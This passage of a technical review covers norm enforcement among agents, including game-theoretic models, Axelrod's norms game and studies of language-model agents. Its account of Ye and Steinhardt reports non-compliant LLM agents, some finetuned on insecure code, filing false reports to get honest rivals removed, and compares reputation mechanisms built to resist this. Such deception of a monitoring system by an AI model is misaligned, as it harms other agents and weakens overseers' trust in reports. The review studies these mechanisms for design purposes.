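On the site where 1,000 users share the 900 units of damage from each forbidden post, suppose that 5% of posts are forbidden and that checking a post lowers the checker's payoff by 0.1 units. A check then saves the users 45 units on average but saves the checker only 0.045, so no self-interested user will check posts. Leaving monitoring and punishment to others while benefiting from the compliance they produce is called second-order free-riding.

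Alechina and colleagues give self-interested agents a reason to check posts by paying them in tokens. The tokens are useful only because an agent must pay one to post. A checker receives tokens only when it finds a forbidden post, since a flat fee for each check would also reward agents that only claimed to have checked.

When violations are accidental, this leads agents to check every post in equilibrium, so they catch every bad one. If 20% of posts are bad regardless of what agents do, finding one pays 1/0.2 = 5 tokens, so an agent earns one token per check on average.

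When authors choose whether to violate the norm, perfect enforcement can't be an equilibrium. The proof supposes that it is and derives a contradiction:

1. If checkers catch every forbidden post, such a post earns its author 0 and an honest one earns 1, so no author submits forbidden posts.
2. If there are no forbidden posts, checkers never earn a reward. An agent that volunteers to check does better to save itself the effort and claim that it found nothing.
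3. If nobody really checks, a forbidden post earns κ, which is more than 1, so authors submit forbidden posts after all.

As in the inspection game, the solution is for the site to call for checks at random, with probability 1 − 1/κ. A forbidden post then survives with probability 1/κ and earns κ if it does, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as an honest post. Authors are therefore indifferent between the two when the site checks half the posts for κ = 2, or 80% of them for κ = 5. The site must wait until a post is submitted before deciding whether to check it, because an author who knew that no check was coming would always break the rule.

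Indifferent authors might submit any mixture of posts, so the designer has to steer them. The designer chooses a tolerable violation rate, β*, and pays checkers 1/β* tokens for each violation they find. If β* is 5%, checkers receive 20 tokens per violation and find one in every 20 posts, so a check again earns one token on average. If authors violated the rules less often than this, a check would earn less than one token on average, which is too little to motivate checking. The scheme therefore works only if violations continue at the chosen rate, which Alechina and colleagues themselves call perverse.

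To keep the rate near β*, the site tracks β, the share of checked posts that turn out to be forbidden, and calls for checks with probability

1 − β*/(βκ).

With κ = 2 and β* = 5%, the rule works as follows:

| Share of posts found to be forbidden | Probability of a check | What pays best for an author |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 37.5% | Violating |
| 5% | 50% | Either |
| 10% | 75% | Complying |

The site uses the basic rate of 1 − 1/κ for perhaps the first 1,000 rounds. After that, it adjusts the rate only when β is more than about two standard deviations from the target.

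Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, following this scheme is an ε-equilibrium, so no agent gains much by deviating. The designer can make β* as small as it likes. But the theorem applies to a population already at β*, and doesn't show that one starting elsewhere will get there. An author's best choice jumps from always violating to never violating as the probability of a check passes 50%, so authors who adapt quickly could keep overshooting the target.

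The supply of tokens matters too. If agents have plenty, nobody volunteers to check, and if they have too few, authors can't post. The scheme keeps the total constant by moving tokens between agents. An author's token goes to a random agent who has room for it, and a random agent who has enough tokens pays for each find. Agents volunteer whenever they hold fewer than some threshold number. (A threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, in which nobody ever checks, so the site has to announce the better equilibrium and ask agents to follow it.)

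The simulations test this token economy with two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and, in the accidental case, a bad-post rate of 20%. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one over a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times greater, which Alechina and colleagues think may still be tolerable. Even from the most unequal starting point, the system approached the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

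In another simulation, five agents each lost one token to pay for a find, instead of one agent losing five. This spared agents sudden large losses but left more of them without tokens. None of these simulations tested whether strategic authors would keep violations near β*, so only the theorem supports that part of the scheme.

The scheme has some protection against cheating. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and returning under another name. The site also picks both the checker and the payer at random. As a result, if two agents arrange for one to submit a forbidden post and the other to collect the reward for finding it, they are as likely to pay the reward as to receive it. A single malicious agent could still halt the whole system by lying about who holds which tokens. Standard methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers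 would prevent this if fewer than a third of the agents were malicious.

Enforcement is worthwhile if the damage C from each forbidden post that appears is large enough. Without checks, every author violates and each round is worth κ − C in total. With checks, Alechina and colleagues value a round at 1 − (1 − 1/κ)α, where α is the cost of a check. If κ is 2 and α is 0.1, checking is worthwhile when C is more than 1.05. Their formula leaves out the damage from forbidden posts that escape a check. With β* at 5%, these make up 2.5% of all posts, and counting their damage raises the threshold to about 1.08.

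### Choosing how strictly to enforce

With tokens, the agents bear the cost of monitoring, but an enforcer that bears this cost itself must decide how much to monitor. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) studies this decision in a traffic simulation. Ten selfish agents travel between randomly chosen gateways along lanes divided into cells. They can't see one another, so a norm for each of the eight lanes sets the direction of travel. The agents know the norms and the probability of detection. They plan their routes with a Markov decision process like the one described earlier, and break a norm when they expect to gain from it.

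When the enforcer detects a violation, it turns the agent round and fines it. The paper gives the fine as 0.1 units of reward in one place and 1 in another. The enforcer loses 0.05 units for each sanction, and the cost of monitoring rises exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents.

The simulations each ran for a million time steps, with detection probabilities from 1% to 13%. The enforcer's profit, meaning its income from fines minus its costs, was highest at a detection probability of 3% and disappeared above about 9%. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi warn that a probability as low as 3% may leave enough violations to defeat the purpose of the norms. They give no figures for violations or near-collisions, so the results show how stricter enforcement affects the enforcer's profit but not how much it improves traffic flow.

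An enforcer funded by fines has a reason to want violations, since perfect compliance would leave it with monitoring costs and no income. It should therefore not set the detection probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that raising the probability from 3% to 9% would reduce the enforcer's profit by 5 units and save the drivers 20 units of delay. The designer would want 9%, but the enforcer would want 3%.

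Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi suggest that more traffic could make stricter enforcement profitable, because income from fines rises with the number of agents. That requires monitoring costs not to rise with the number of agents, but in this simulation they do.

### The enforcer as a player

In the models above, the sanction follows automatically once someone finds a violation. In *An Attacker Model for Normative Multi-agent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2007) instead treat the enforcer as a player who decides whether to count an act as a violation and whether to sanction it. An "attacker", their term for an agent that tries to profit from breaking a norm, predicts both decisions before it acts.

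To do so, it represents the enforcer as an agent with beliefs, desires and goals. Their earlier paper, *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (2005), sums up the idea by equating the wishes of the normative system with the commands that the agent receives. In the 2007 version, an agent has an obligation to do x, with sanction s, if these conditions hold:

- The enforcer wants x and has made the agent responsible for it.
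- If the agent doesn't do x, the enforcer wants to count this as a violation, and if it counts a violation, it wants to impose s.
- Other things being equal, the enforcer would prefer to have no violations and impose no sanctions.
- The agent wants to avoid s.
- The enforcer is able to count the violation and to impose s.

For each of its options, the agent predicts which response by the enforcer would best satisfy the enforcer's ranked motives. It then chooses the option whose predicted outcome best satisfies its own motives. In one example, an agent wants something that its obligation rules out. If the agent pursues it, the enforcer will count this as a violation and sanction the agent. The agent cares more about avoiding the sanction than about getting what it wants, so it complies.

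In another example, the agent can create a situation that the enforcer considers more urgent than punishing violations, and dealing with that situation makes the sanction impossible. The enforcer still counts the violation but doesn't punish it. The agent can predict this, so it breaks the norm.

Boella and van der Torre list other ways to escape a sanction, such as bribing officials, gaining immunity by entering parliament, or making the sanction more trouble than it is worth. They also describe a paradox in which an agent benefits from breaking a second rule. If the enforcer can apply only one sanction, and the second rule's milder sanction takes priority, the agent escapes the harsher one. Very harsh sanctions can cause a related problem, since the threat of further sanctions cannot deter an agent that already faces the maximum.

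We can add the enforcer's decision to the deterrence rule by splitting the detection probability into two factors. Let d be the chance that someone notices the violation and w the chance that the enforcer then imposes the sanction. The agent violates when

g > d × w × s.

On the posting site, noticing 60% of forbidden posts would deter authors if the enforcer punished every post it noticed. If it lets three in ten of those posts go unpunished, the product of d and w is only 42%, and authors are better off violating the norm.

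Boella and van der Torre's own model has no probabilities. The agent is certain how the enforcer will respond and believes the enforcer will know what it has done. The model can therefore explain why an enforcer fails to punish a violation it knows about, but not why an agent would take a 40% risk of discovery. The violator also moves first and the enforcer reacts, which is the reverse of inspector leadership. An enforcer irrevocably committed to punishing every violation couldn't be distracted this way, but it would have to leave the more urgent problem unattended.

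### Dishonest reports

Alechina and colleagues assume that a checker who finds a violation can prove it almost instantly, so false accusations achieve nothing. Violations of norms written in ordinary language can seldom be proved this way. Ye and Steinhardt study language-model agents that can report one another, where some of the agents lie.

Besides the marketing site described earlier, they built two simulations. In one, chatbot services compete in pairs to answer the same request, and simulated users vote for the better answer. In the other, fishing companies share a lake whose fish stock regrows unless they take too much. Each simulation lasts 15 rounds, and half the agents are non-compliant.

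Ye and Steinhardt produced the non-compliant agents in two ways. They finetuned a model (trained it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Separately, they wrote three prompts that told agents to win at all costs, two of which also encouraged misuse of the reporting system to different degrees. These four kinds of non-compliant agent across three environments make 12 settings.

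Under a simple rule that removes any reported agent, non-compliant agents reported competitors who had done nothing wrong. When the non-compliant agents were finetuned, the rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators on the marketing site and in the chatbot competition, although nobody had trained the finetuned agents to misuse reports.

In the fishing simulation, most of the finetuned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that removing any competitor helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing company gains most by removing a company that really is overfishing. On this account, the agents are honest when it benefits them. But the rate of false reports hardly changed when the number of competitors rose from 16 to 64, even though removing one rival matters less in a larger group. This may mean that the models don't adjust to the strength of the incentive.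 But a self-interested agent that loses nothing by making false reports would also be expected to behave this way, since even a small gain would be reason enough to make them.

Ye and Steinhardt scored five mechanisms on how well they remove violators without removing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Effect of a report | Cost of a false report to the reporter | Settings where it scored best | Lowest score |
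|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | None | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | A small language model reviews the target and removes clear violators | None | 2 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As Checked | Removal | 5 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Counts towards a review, in proportion to the reporter's reputation | Lower reputation | 1 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote | A larger loss of reputation each time | 4 | 1.77 |

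Backfire did best where prompts encouraged agents to misuse reports, because every lie the reviewer caught removed a non-compliant agent. It did worst in the chatbot competition with finetuned agents. Honest agents and the reviewer both sometimes make mistakes, and under Backfire a single rejected report removes the agent that filed it.

The last two mechanisms reduce a reporter's influence instead. If v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false, its reputation is

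ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + φ).

Under RepVote, the penalty φ is simply f. Under EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to φ, the next adds 6, the next 9 and so on, so φ = 3f(f + 1)/2. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3 under both. After one valid and two false reports, the two mechanisms give

- RepVote: (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 3/6 = 0.50
- EscRepVote: (2 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 9) = 3/13 = 0.23.

A review takes place when the reputations of the agents reporting a target add up to at least 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a review alone, while an agent with a reputation of 0.23 needs two others with the same reputation. To get its reputation back to 2/3, an agent with two false reports needs four valid reports in total under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote.

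The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from keeping their influence by mixing false reports with true ones. Under RepVote, an agent can lie in up to a third of its reports indefinitely without its reputation settling below 2/3. With a constant penalty of 3 for each false report, it could still lie in up to a seventh of them. Under EscRepVote, an agent that keeps lying at any steady rate eventually loses nearly all its influence. Ye and Steinhardt's formulas imply that an agent could include 100 false reports in 300 under RepVote, 42 with the constant penalty and only 9 under EscRepVote, if its reputation must never drop below 2/3.

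The same formula penalises honest agents that make mistakes. If 5% of an honest agent's reports are judged false, through its own error or the reviewer's, its reputation under EscRepVote falls to 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.38 after 400. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but on a platform that runs for years, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose influence unless old mistakes expired or the penalty depended on the proportion of false reports.

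EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in the other, 0.01 behind RepVote. In eight settings it also used less of the reviewer's time than Checked did. A designer who doesn't know what kind of non-compliant agents to expect therefore has good reason to choose it, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend.

Small differences between the mechanisms deserve less weight because each score is an average over eight runs of the simulation. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalty factors using four runs each, EscRepVote with its usual factor of 3 scored 3.40 on the marketing site with finetuned agents, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. In the chatbot competition with agents told only to win, it scored 3.13 instead of 3.93. Differences between runs can therefore be larger than the gap between first and second place in several settings. EscRepVote's more convincing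 advantage is that it never scored close to 1, whereas Naive, Checked and Backfire each fell below 1 in at least one setting.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified, with agents that are either good or bad, and that a sophisticated agent might try to deceive the reviewer itself. Their mathematical analysis covers a single agent that lies at a constant rate, and leaves out agents that adapt to their current reputation or coordinate with others. They varied only how a mechanism weighs reports; reporting was always voluntary and removal always permanent.

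The scores also measure which agents get removed, not whether the threat of removal makes agents comply. A mechanism could score well by removing agents that never respond to sanctions. To measure deterrence, one would compare the violation rates of the same kinds of agent with and without the mechanism, or vary the chance of removal.

Reporting does not reduce the reporter's reward in these simulations, and the compliant agents report violations without being rewarded for it. The experiments therefore test whether a mechanism can withstand dishonest reports, but not whether self-interested agents would file honest ones. Ye and Steinhardt suggest giving small bonuses for accurate reports or making agents review one another periodically. Bonuses would run into the problem in Alechina and colleagues' proof, because agents would earn less from them as violations became rarer. Compulsory reviews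 avoid that problem only if someone can distinguish real reviews from careless ones. Another option is to punish agents for failing to report or punish violators, which requires agents to meet repeatedly.

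## Repeated interaction and learning agents

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish a violation without an inspector by refusing to cooperate afterwards. How well this works depends on how much they value future payoffs and how often they notice violations. If the agents learn from experience, it also depends on what they have learned so far.

### Retaliation as a sanction

Suppose two agents meet every day. Each gets 3 if both comply with a norm and 1 if both violate it. If only one violates, the violator gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single meeting, each does best to violate. But suppose that both comply until someone violates the norm, and from then on both violate it forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff tomorrow. Complying forever is worth

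3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1 − δ).

Violating today earns 5, followed by 1 a day, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Now suppose the other agent notices a violation only with probability q, and otherwise carries on as before. Violating once and then complying is worth

5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3]/(1 − δ).

This is no better than complying forever when δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 2/3 if the other agent notices half of all violations, and 0.91 if it notices a tenth. Violating every day until caught has the same threshold, because an agent that has escaped notice faces the same choice as the day before. (The calculation assumes that a victim can't infer the violation from its own payoff, as when the harm appears late or has many possible causes.)

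The deterrence rule also applies here, with lost cooperation as the sanction. An agent gains 2 from a violation but, if it is noticed, loses 2 a day from the next day on, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 the loss is 18, so noticing one violation in nine is enough to deter violations.

Permanent retaliation is fragile, though. If there is a 1% chance each day that an agent mistakes compliance for a violation, cooperation lasts only 100 days on average. Retaliating also lowers the retaliator's payoff by 2 a day, so after a violation both agents would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an agent that expects this.

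Compliance is never the only equilibrium. Violating every day is an equilibrium whatever the discount factor, since nobody gains by complying alone. The agents could also take turns to violate. The agent whose turn it is to comply gets 0 today, 5 tomorrow and so on, for a total value of 5δ/(1 − δ²), while breaking the arrangement is worth 1/(1 − δ). Taking turns is therefore stable when δ is at least 1/4, so some agents too impatient to sustain full compliance can still sustain alternating violations. More generally, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each of them more than 1, a result known as the folk theorem.

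Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, treat this multiplicity as a defining feature of norms. They cite Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. They also cite an experiment in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings, and their customers would presumably have been better off with no norm.

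Retaliation by withdrawing cooperation is also poorly targeted in a larger group. If one of 20 agents violates the norm and everyone stops cooperating, 19 innocent agents suffer. Punishing only the violator avoids this, but then some agent has to give up part of its own payoff to carry out the punishment.

### Axelrod's norms game

Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) asked whether costly punishment can survive among agents that don't reason about the future, when successful behaviour simply spreads. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, re-implemented the model, which works as follows:

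1. Each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Each level is one of eight values from 0 to 1, coded in three bits.
2. Each agent in turn gets an opportunity to defect. It knows S, the chance that any given other agent would see it, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1. It defects if its boldness is greater than S.
3. A defection earns the defector 3 and costs every other agent 1.
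4. An agent that sees the defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing costs 2 and takes 9 from the defector.
5. After four rounds, agents whose payoff is at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one. The program then restores the population to 20. Each copied bit has a 1% chance of flipping.

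If every agent punished every defection it saw, a defector would expect to lose 19 × 9 × S = 171S, where S is the chance that any given agent sees the defection. This loss exceeds the 3 gained by defecting whenever S is above about 1.8%. But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so second-order free-riding (leaving punishment to others) usually spreads until nobody punishes and everyone defects. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

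Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. An agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it may now be punished too. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices this failure with probability S and punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. As before, punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the target's by 9. If everyone is fully vengeful, an agent that doesn't punish a defection it sees loses an expected 18 × 9 × S = 162S, which is more than the 2 it would lose by punishing as long as S is above about 1.2%. The norm survived in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

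Galan and Izquierdo found that this result depended on stopping early and on some arbitrary choices:

| Version of the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, 100 generations | Almost always established |
| Axelrod's settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | Collapsed much sooner, and more lastingly |
| Both costs of metapunishment divided by 10 | Collapsed quickly |
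| Parents chosen by comparing two random agents | Collapsed quickly, in nearly every run |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |

In the last row, a bigger temptation surprisingly strengthens the norm, because agents spread by doing better than their rivals. A defection puts the defector 4 ahead of each rival, because it gains 3 and they each lose 1. If everyone punishes, the defector expects to lose 171S, but each rival also loses 2S on average by punishing, so punishment sets the defector back 169S relative to each rival. Boldness therefore settles near 4/169, or 2.4%. Agents defect only when S is below 2.4%, and a silent witness is then almost certain to escape notice. Vengefulness stops being an advantage and drifts downwards until defecting is an advantage again. With a gain of 10, boldness settles near 11/169, or 6.5%. Defections are then easier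 to see, so silent witnesses are caught often enough to keep vengefulness high.

Like the checkers who earn tokens only for the violations they find, these enforcers need some violations to keep them at work.

The payoffs are also extreme. In one round, an agent can gain 3 from defecting but lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo consider weaker metapunishment more realistic. For example, people may criticise a colleague for being late, but they seldom criticise as strongly those who didn't complain. A single trait, vengefulness, also controls how readily an agent punishes both defectors and witnesses who fail to punish them. If these two tendencies could vary separately, Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last, because agents that obeyed it and left enforcement to others would do better. A modeller who adds a metanorm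 should therefore check that the same agents have a reason to enforce it.

### The norms game with language models

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents play a version of this game. Each agent's prompt gave its boldness and vengefulness as scores out of 7. The agents either took a test worth about 50 points or cheated, which earned 30 more on average. After they saw everyone's scores, they discussed them, and a speaker could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another agent. The amounts for cheating and punishment are ten times Axelrod's, but the listed payoffs don't include any harm that cheating does to the other agents.

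Groups with high scores for both traits punished most, but their ten runs varied widely. In one run all the agents punished one another, and in others nobody punished. In two runs nearly everyone cheated, and the agents who punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but it is the reverse of Axelrod's, since it protects violators from enforcement. When the better-scoring agents' traits were allowed to spread over 40 generations, both traits came to hover around intermediate values.

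In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents, run by a Llama 3 model, split restaurant bills. Ordering the expensive meal counted as defection. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy, such as defecting until punished or punishing both defectors and those who fail to punish them (the "moralist" strategy). Across six simulations of ten rounds each, the defecting strategy took over when the prompts let the model decide the cost of punishment. It died out when being punished cost three or six times as much as punishing.

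The agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly but switched between them according to a formula. Each agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent's strategy with a probability that rose with the other's lead (73% for a lead of 1). The spread of cooperation therefore reflects the formula and the payoffs more than any reasoning about norms by the model. Anagnou and Salge object more broadly that experimenters usually tell the agents what to value, so the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs and we learn little about what the models would enforce if left to themselves. Punishment may also fail to help, as it did in the public goods games (a type of experiment covered in a later section) of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

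### Learning from sanctions by trial and error

A reinforcement learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its total reward. It responds to sanctions it has experienced, not to those that are only announced, so fines with the same expected value may deter it differently, contrary to the deterrence rule for risk-neutral agents. Suppose a violation earns 1, and 2% of violations lead to a fine of 100. The expected fine is 2, so a risk-neutral agent that knows the odds complies. But a learner that has violated the norm 30 times still has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of never having been fined, in which case it has only gained from violating. If the fine were 4 and the chance of receiving it 50%, the expected fine would also be 2, but 97% of learners would be fined at least once within five violations. Rare, heavy fines are therefore a poor choice for agents that learn only from their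 own experience.

Agents that learn from one another's punishments have more evidence to learn from. If each violation has a 2% chance of being fined, 20 agents that each violate the norm 30 times will incur about 12 fines between them. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) makes such information available by adding a public record to a Markov game. Whenever agent i is in a position to punish agent j, the record gains an entry (i, j, c, z), where c is what i had observed, and z is 1 if i punished j and 0 if it did not. Rewards stay private. For drivers, for example, any car within earshot is an opportunity to honk, honking counts as disapproval, and not honking counts as approval.

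Each agent trains a classifier on a record of past punishments to predict which behaviour the group will punish. It also has a built-in motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. When a few agents happen to punish the same behaviour early on, others learn the pattern and join in, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. In two games that require collective effort, groups of these agents free-rode less and earned more per agent. The norm they reach depends partly on chance and may not be the best one available.

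By giving agents a built-in motive to punish, the model excludes second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others. Without that motive, self-interested witnesses might punish only one violation in ten to save themselves trouble. Nine in ten entries in the record would then show approval, and the classifier would wrongly learn that the group usually tolerates the behaviour.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which agents recover whatever they lose by punishing. The agents move around a grid eating berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent begins to get only 1 point from each berry. By then it has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which colour did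 the harm.

The experiment compares three sets of rules. One has no taboo, one forbids the poisonous berry, and one forbids both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that eats a forbidden berry gets a mark that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the shooter receives those 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

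The taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents because punishment comes soon after the meal and is therefore a much clearer signal than the delayed poisoning. More surprisingly, adding the pointless taboo made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. To punish, an agent has to learn to recognise the mark, move into range and aim. If agents begin by eating all the colours equally often, one forbidden colour gets them marked after one berry in 24, and two get them marked after one in 12. The extra violations give agents more practice at enforcement, which carries over to the poisonous berry because both violations produce the same mark.

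*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) introduced the idea of a "silly rule" but explained it differently. Agents that see others enforce trivial rules learn whether the group is likely to enforce important ones. If the trivial rules place no burden on agents, groups with more of them do better.

Köster and colleagues' result is about agents learning what to avoid, not resisting temptation. Berries are plentiful, so an agent loses little by choosing another colour, and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. An agent that knew which berry was poisonous would therefore have no reason to break the taboo. A pointless rule may be less useful where agents already know how to punish but would rather leave punishing to others, unless they profit from each punishment, as they do here.

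### Inferring norms from behaviour

An agent can also infer a norm without seeing any punishment, by observing which opportunities other agents pass up. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan model this with Bayesian rule induction. Each agent starts with a probability for every candidate norm and updates these probabilities as it watches the others, using a model of what they would do with and without the norm.

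For example, suppose an agent in the orchard thinks there is a 10% chance of a norm against taking apples from someone else's territory. It expects others to take such an apple 80% of the time without the norm and 5% of the time with it (illustrative figures). Seeing someone leave an apple is then 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as likely under the norm. The probability of the norm rises from 10% to 35% after one such observation, 71% after two and 92% after three. If the agent then sees someone take an apple, which is 16 times as likely without the norm, the probability falls to 43%.

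Compliance is informative only if the agent gives up something it wants. If agents are full and therefore 90% likely to ignore an apple anyway, seeing them leave it tells an observer almost nothing.

For each norm an agent violates, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract from its reward a penalty multiplied by the agent's belief that the norm exists. In practice, their agents use one of two shortcuts. Some comply with every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. Others randomly sample a set of norms according to their beliefs and obey it for a while before sampling again, so an agent that is 40% sure of a norm follows it about 40% of the time.

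In the simulations, newcomers learned the existing norms with orders of magnitude less experience than reinforcement learners need. The norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents, and groups that began with different beliefs could converge on a shared set.

These results depend on each learner assuming that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly complies. If many agents broke a norm for gain, a learner would take their violations as evidence that no norm existed and might start violating it too. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan can guarantee that a norm is stable only by setting the violation cost high enough. This cost works like norm sensitivity, so an agent without the cost would have no reason to obey a norm merely because it had inferred that the norm existed.

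### Hidden norms and language-model agents

Two studies from late 2026 test whether language models can work out a norm they haven't been told. In NormGym, Li and colleagues place a newcomer among six to ten agents in a setting such as a café. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn one of 50 arbitrary norms while running its own errands. The norms concern where agents may walk, when they may move, how they queue and who may use which seats or doors. A red X marks anyone who violates the norm. The newcomer then carries its final guess at the norm into new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

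The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands when violations didn't count. The best human result for each norm averaged 88% across half of the norms.

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after observing compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this guess, but revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the guess much earlier. Public sanctions are therefore less useful to these models than the calculation for 12 shared fines suggests. Fine-tuning a small model on related tasks raised its success from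 0 to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn a hidden norm when other agents respond to violations by withholding help. The newcomer answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows the norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they reply "No response." Newcomers that only remembered the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a frontier model. Adding a component that edits each message to fit the community's norms helped considerably, but the results varied with the model and the type of norm.

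The other agents sometimes had personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy most. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply, by more than half for the component that had worked best, which suggests that newcomers copied the wasteful habits instead of skipping them.

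Li and colleagues found less copying. They added an unenforced habit to the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and the model never mistook the habit for the norm, although it did worse on two of the eight. This may be partly because they tested only norms the model found easy. A red X also identifies the offending move, whereas a refusal to answer could be a reaction to anything in the message. A community that wants newcomers to learn its norms would do better to say what it is punishing.

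### Ignorance or gain

A newcomer may take a forbidden shortcut because it doesn't know the norm, or because it knows the norm but prefers the shortcut. Li and colleagues helped to separate these explanations by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, which raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%. Most of its failures therefore came from ignorance. The remaining 9.3% could include deliberate violations, but probably not many, because the informed model made no mistakes on norms about where agents may walk, even though the shortest route broke those too. It failed only on norms that required it to keep track of time, other agents or shared resources. But NormGym punishes every violation, so it can't show whether the model would have resisted a shortcut that nobody was likely to notice.

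The right response to violations depends on whether agents don't know the norm or break it for gain. Suppose agents break a norm 40% of the time. If half of them don't know the norm and break it 80% of the time, while the rest always comply, publishing the norm could end the violations. If they all know the norm and break it for gain, publishing it will change nothing, and the designer needs better detection or a larger sanction.

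If violations fall when the detection rate rises, the agent may have been breaking the norm for gain, or it may have learned from a sanction that the norm exists. To better separate these explanations, an experimenter can state the norm, check that the agent can apply it by asking it to judge other agents' actions, and only then vary the gain, the detection probability and the sanction. Rewarding correct judgements would give a self-interested agent a reason not to feign ignorance.

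Many agents will be somewhere in between, suspecting that a norm exists without being sure. If b is the agent's belief that the norm exists and is enforced, and k is the fixed cost it attaches to breaking a norm, the deterrence rule becomes: violate when

g > b(ps + k).

An agent with g = 1, ps = 1.5 and k = 0.5 complies if it is certain of the norm, because 2 is more than 1. If it is only 40% sure, the right-hand side is 0.8 and it violates the norm. Raising the expected sanction to 2.5 would bring the right-hand side to 1.2 and make the doubtful agent comply. Compliance after a fine increases therefore doesn't prove that the agent was sure of the norm when it broke it.

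## Calibrating the model against behaviour

The deterrence rule predicts only whether an agent will break a norm, but an agent that faces the same choice 100 times may break it 73 times. To predict that rate, a modeller needs a choice rule that includes some randomness, and values for its parameters. Calibration means choosing those values so that the model's predictions match the behaviour of actual agents.

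The usual choice rule is the logit, which *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes as by far the most common in applied work. For an all-or-nothing violation it is

P(violate) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(g − ps − m))).

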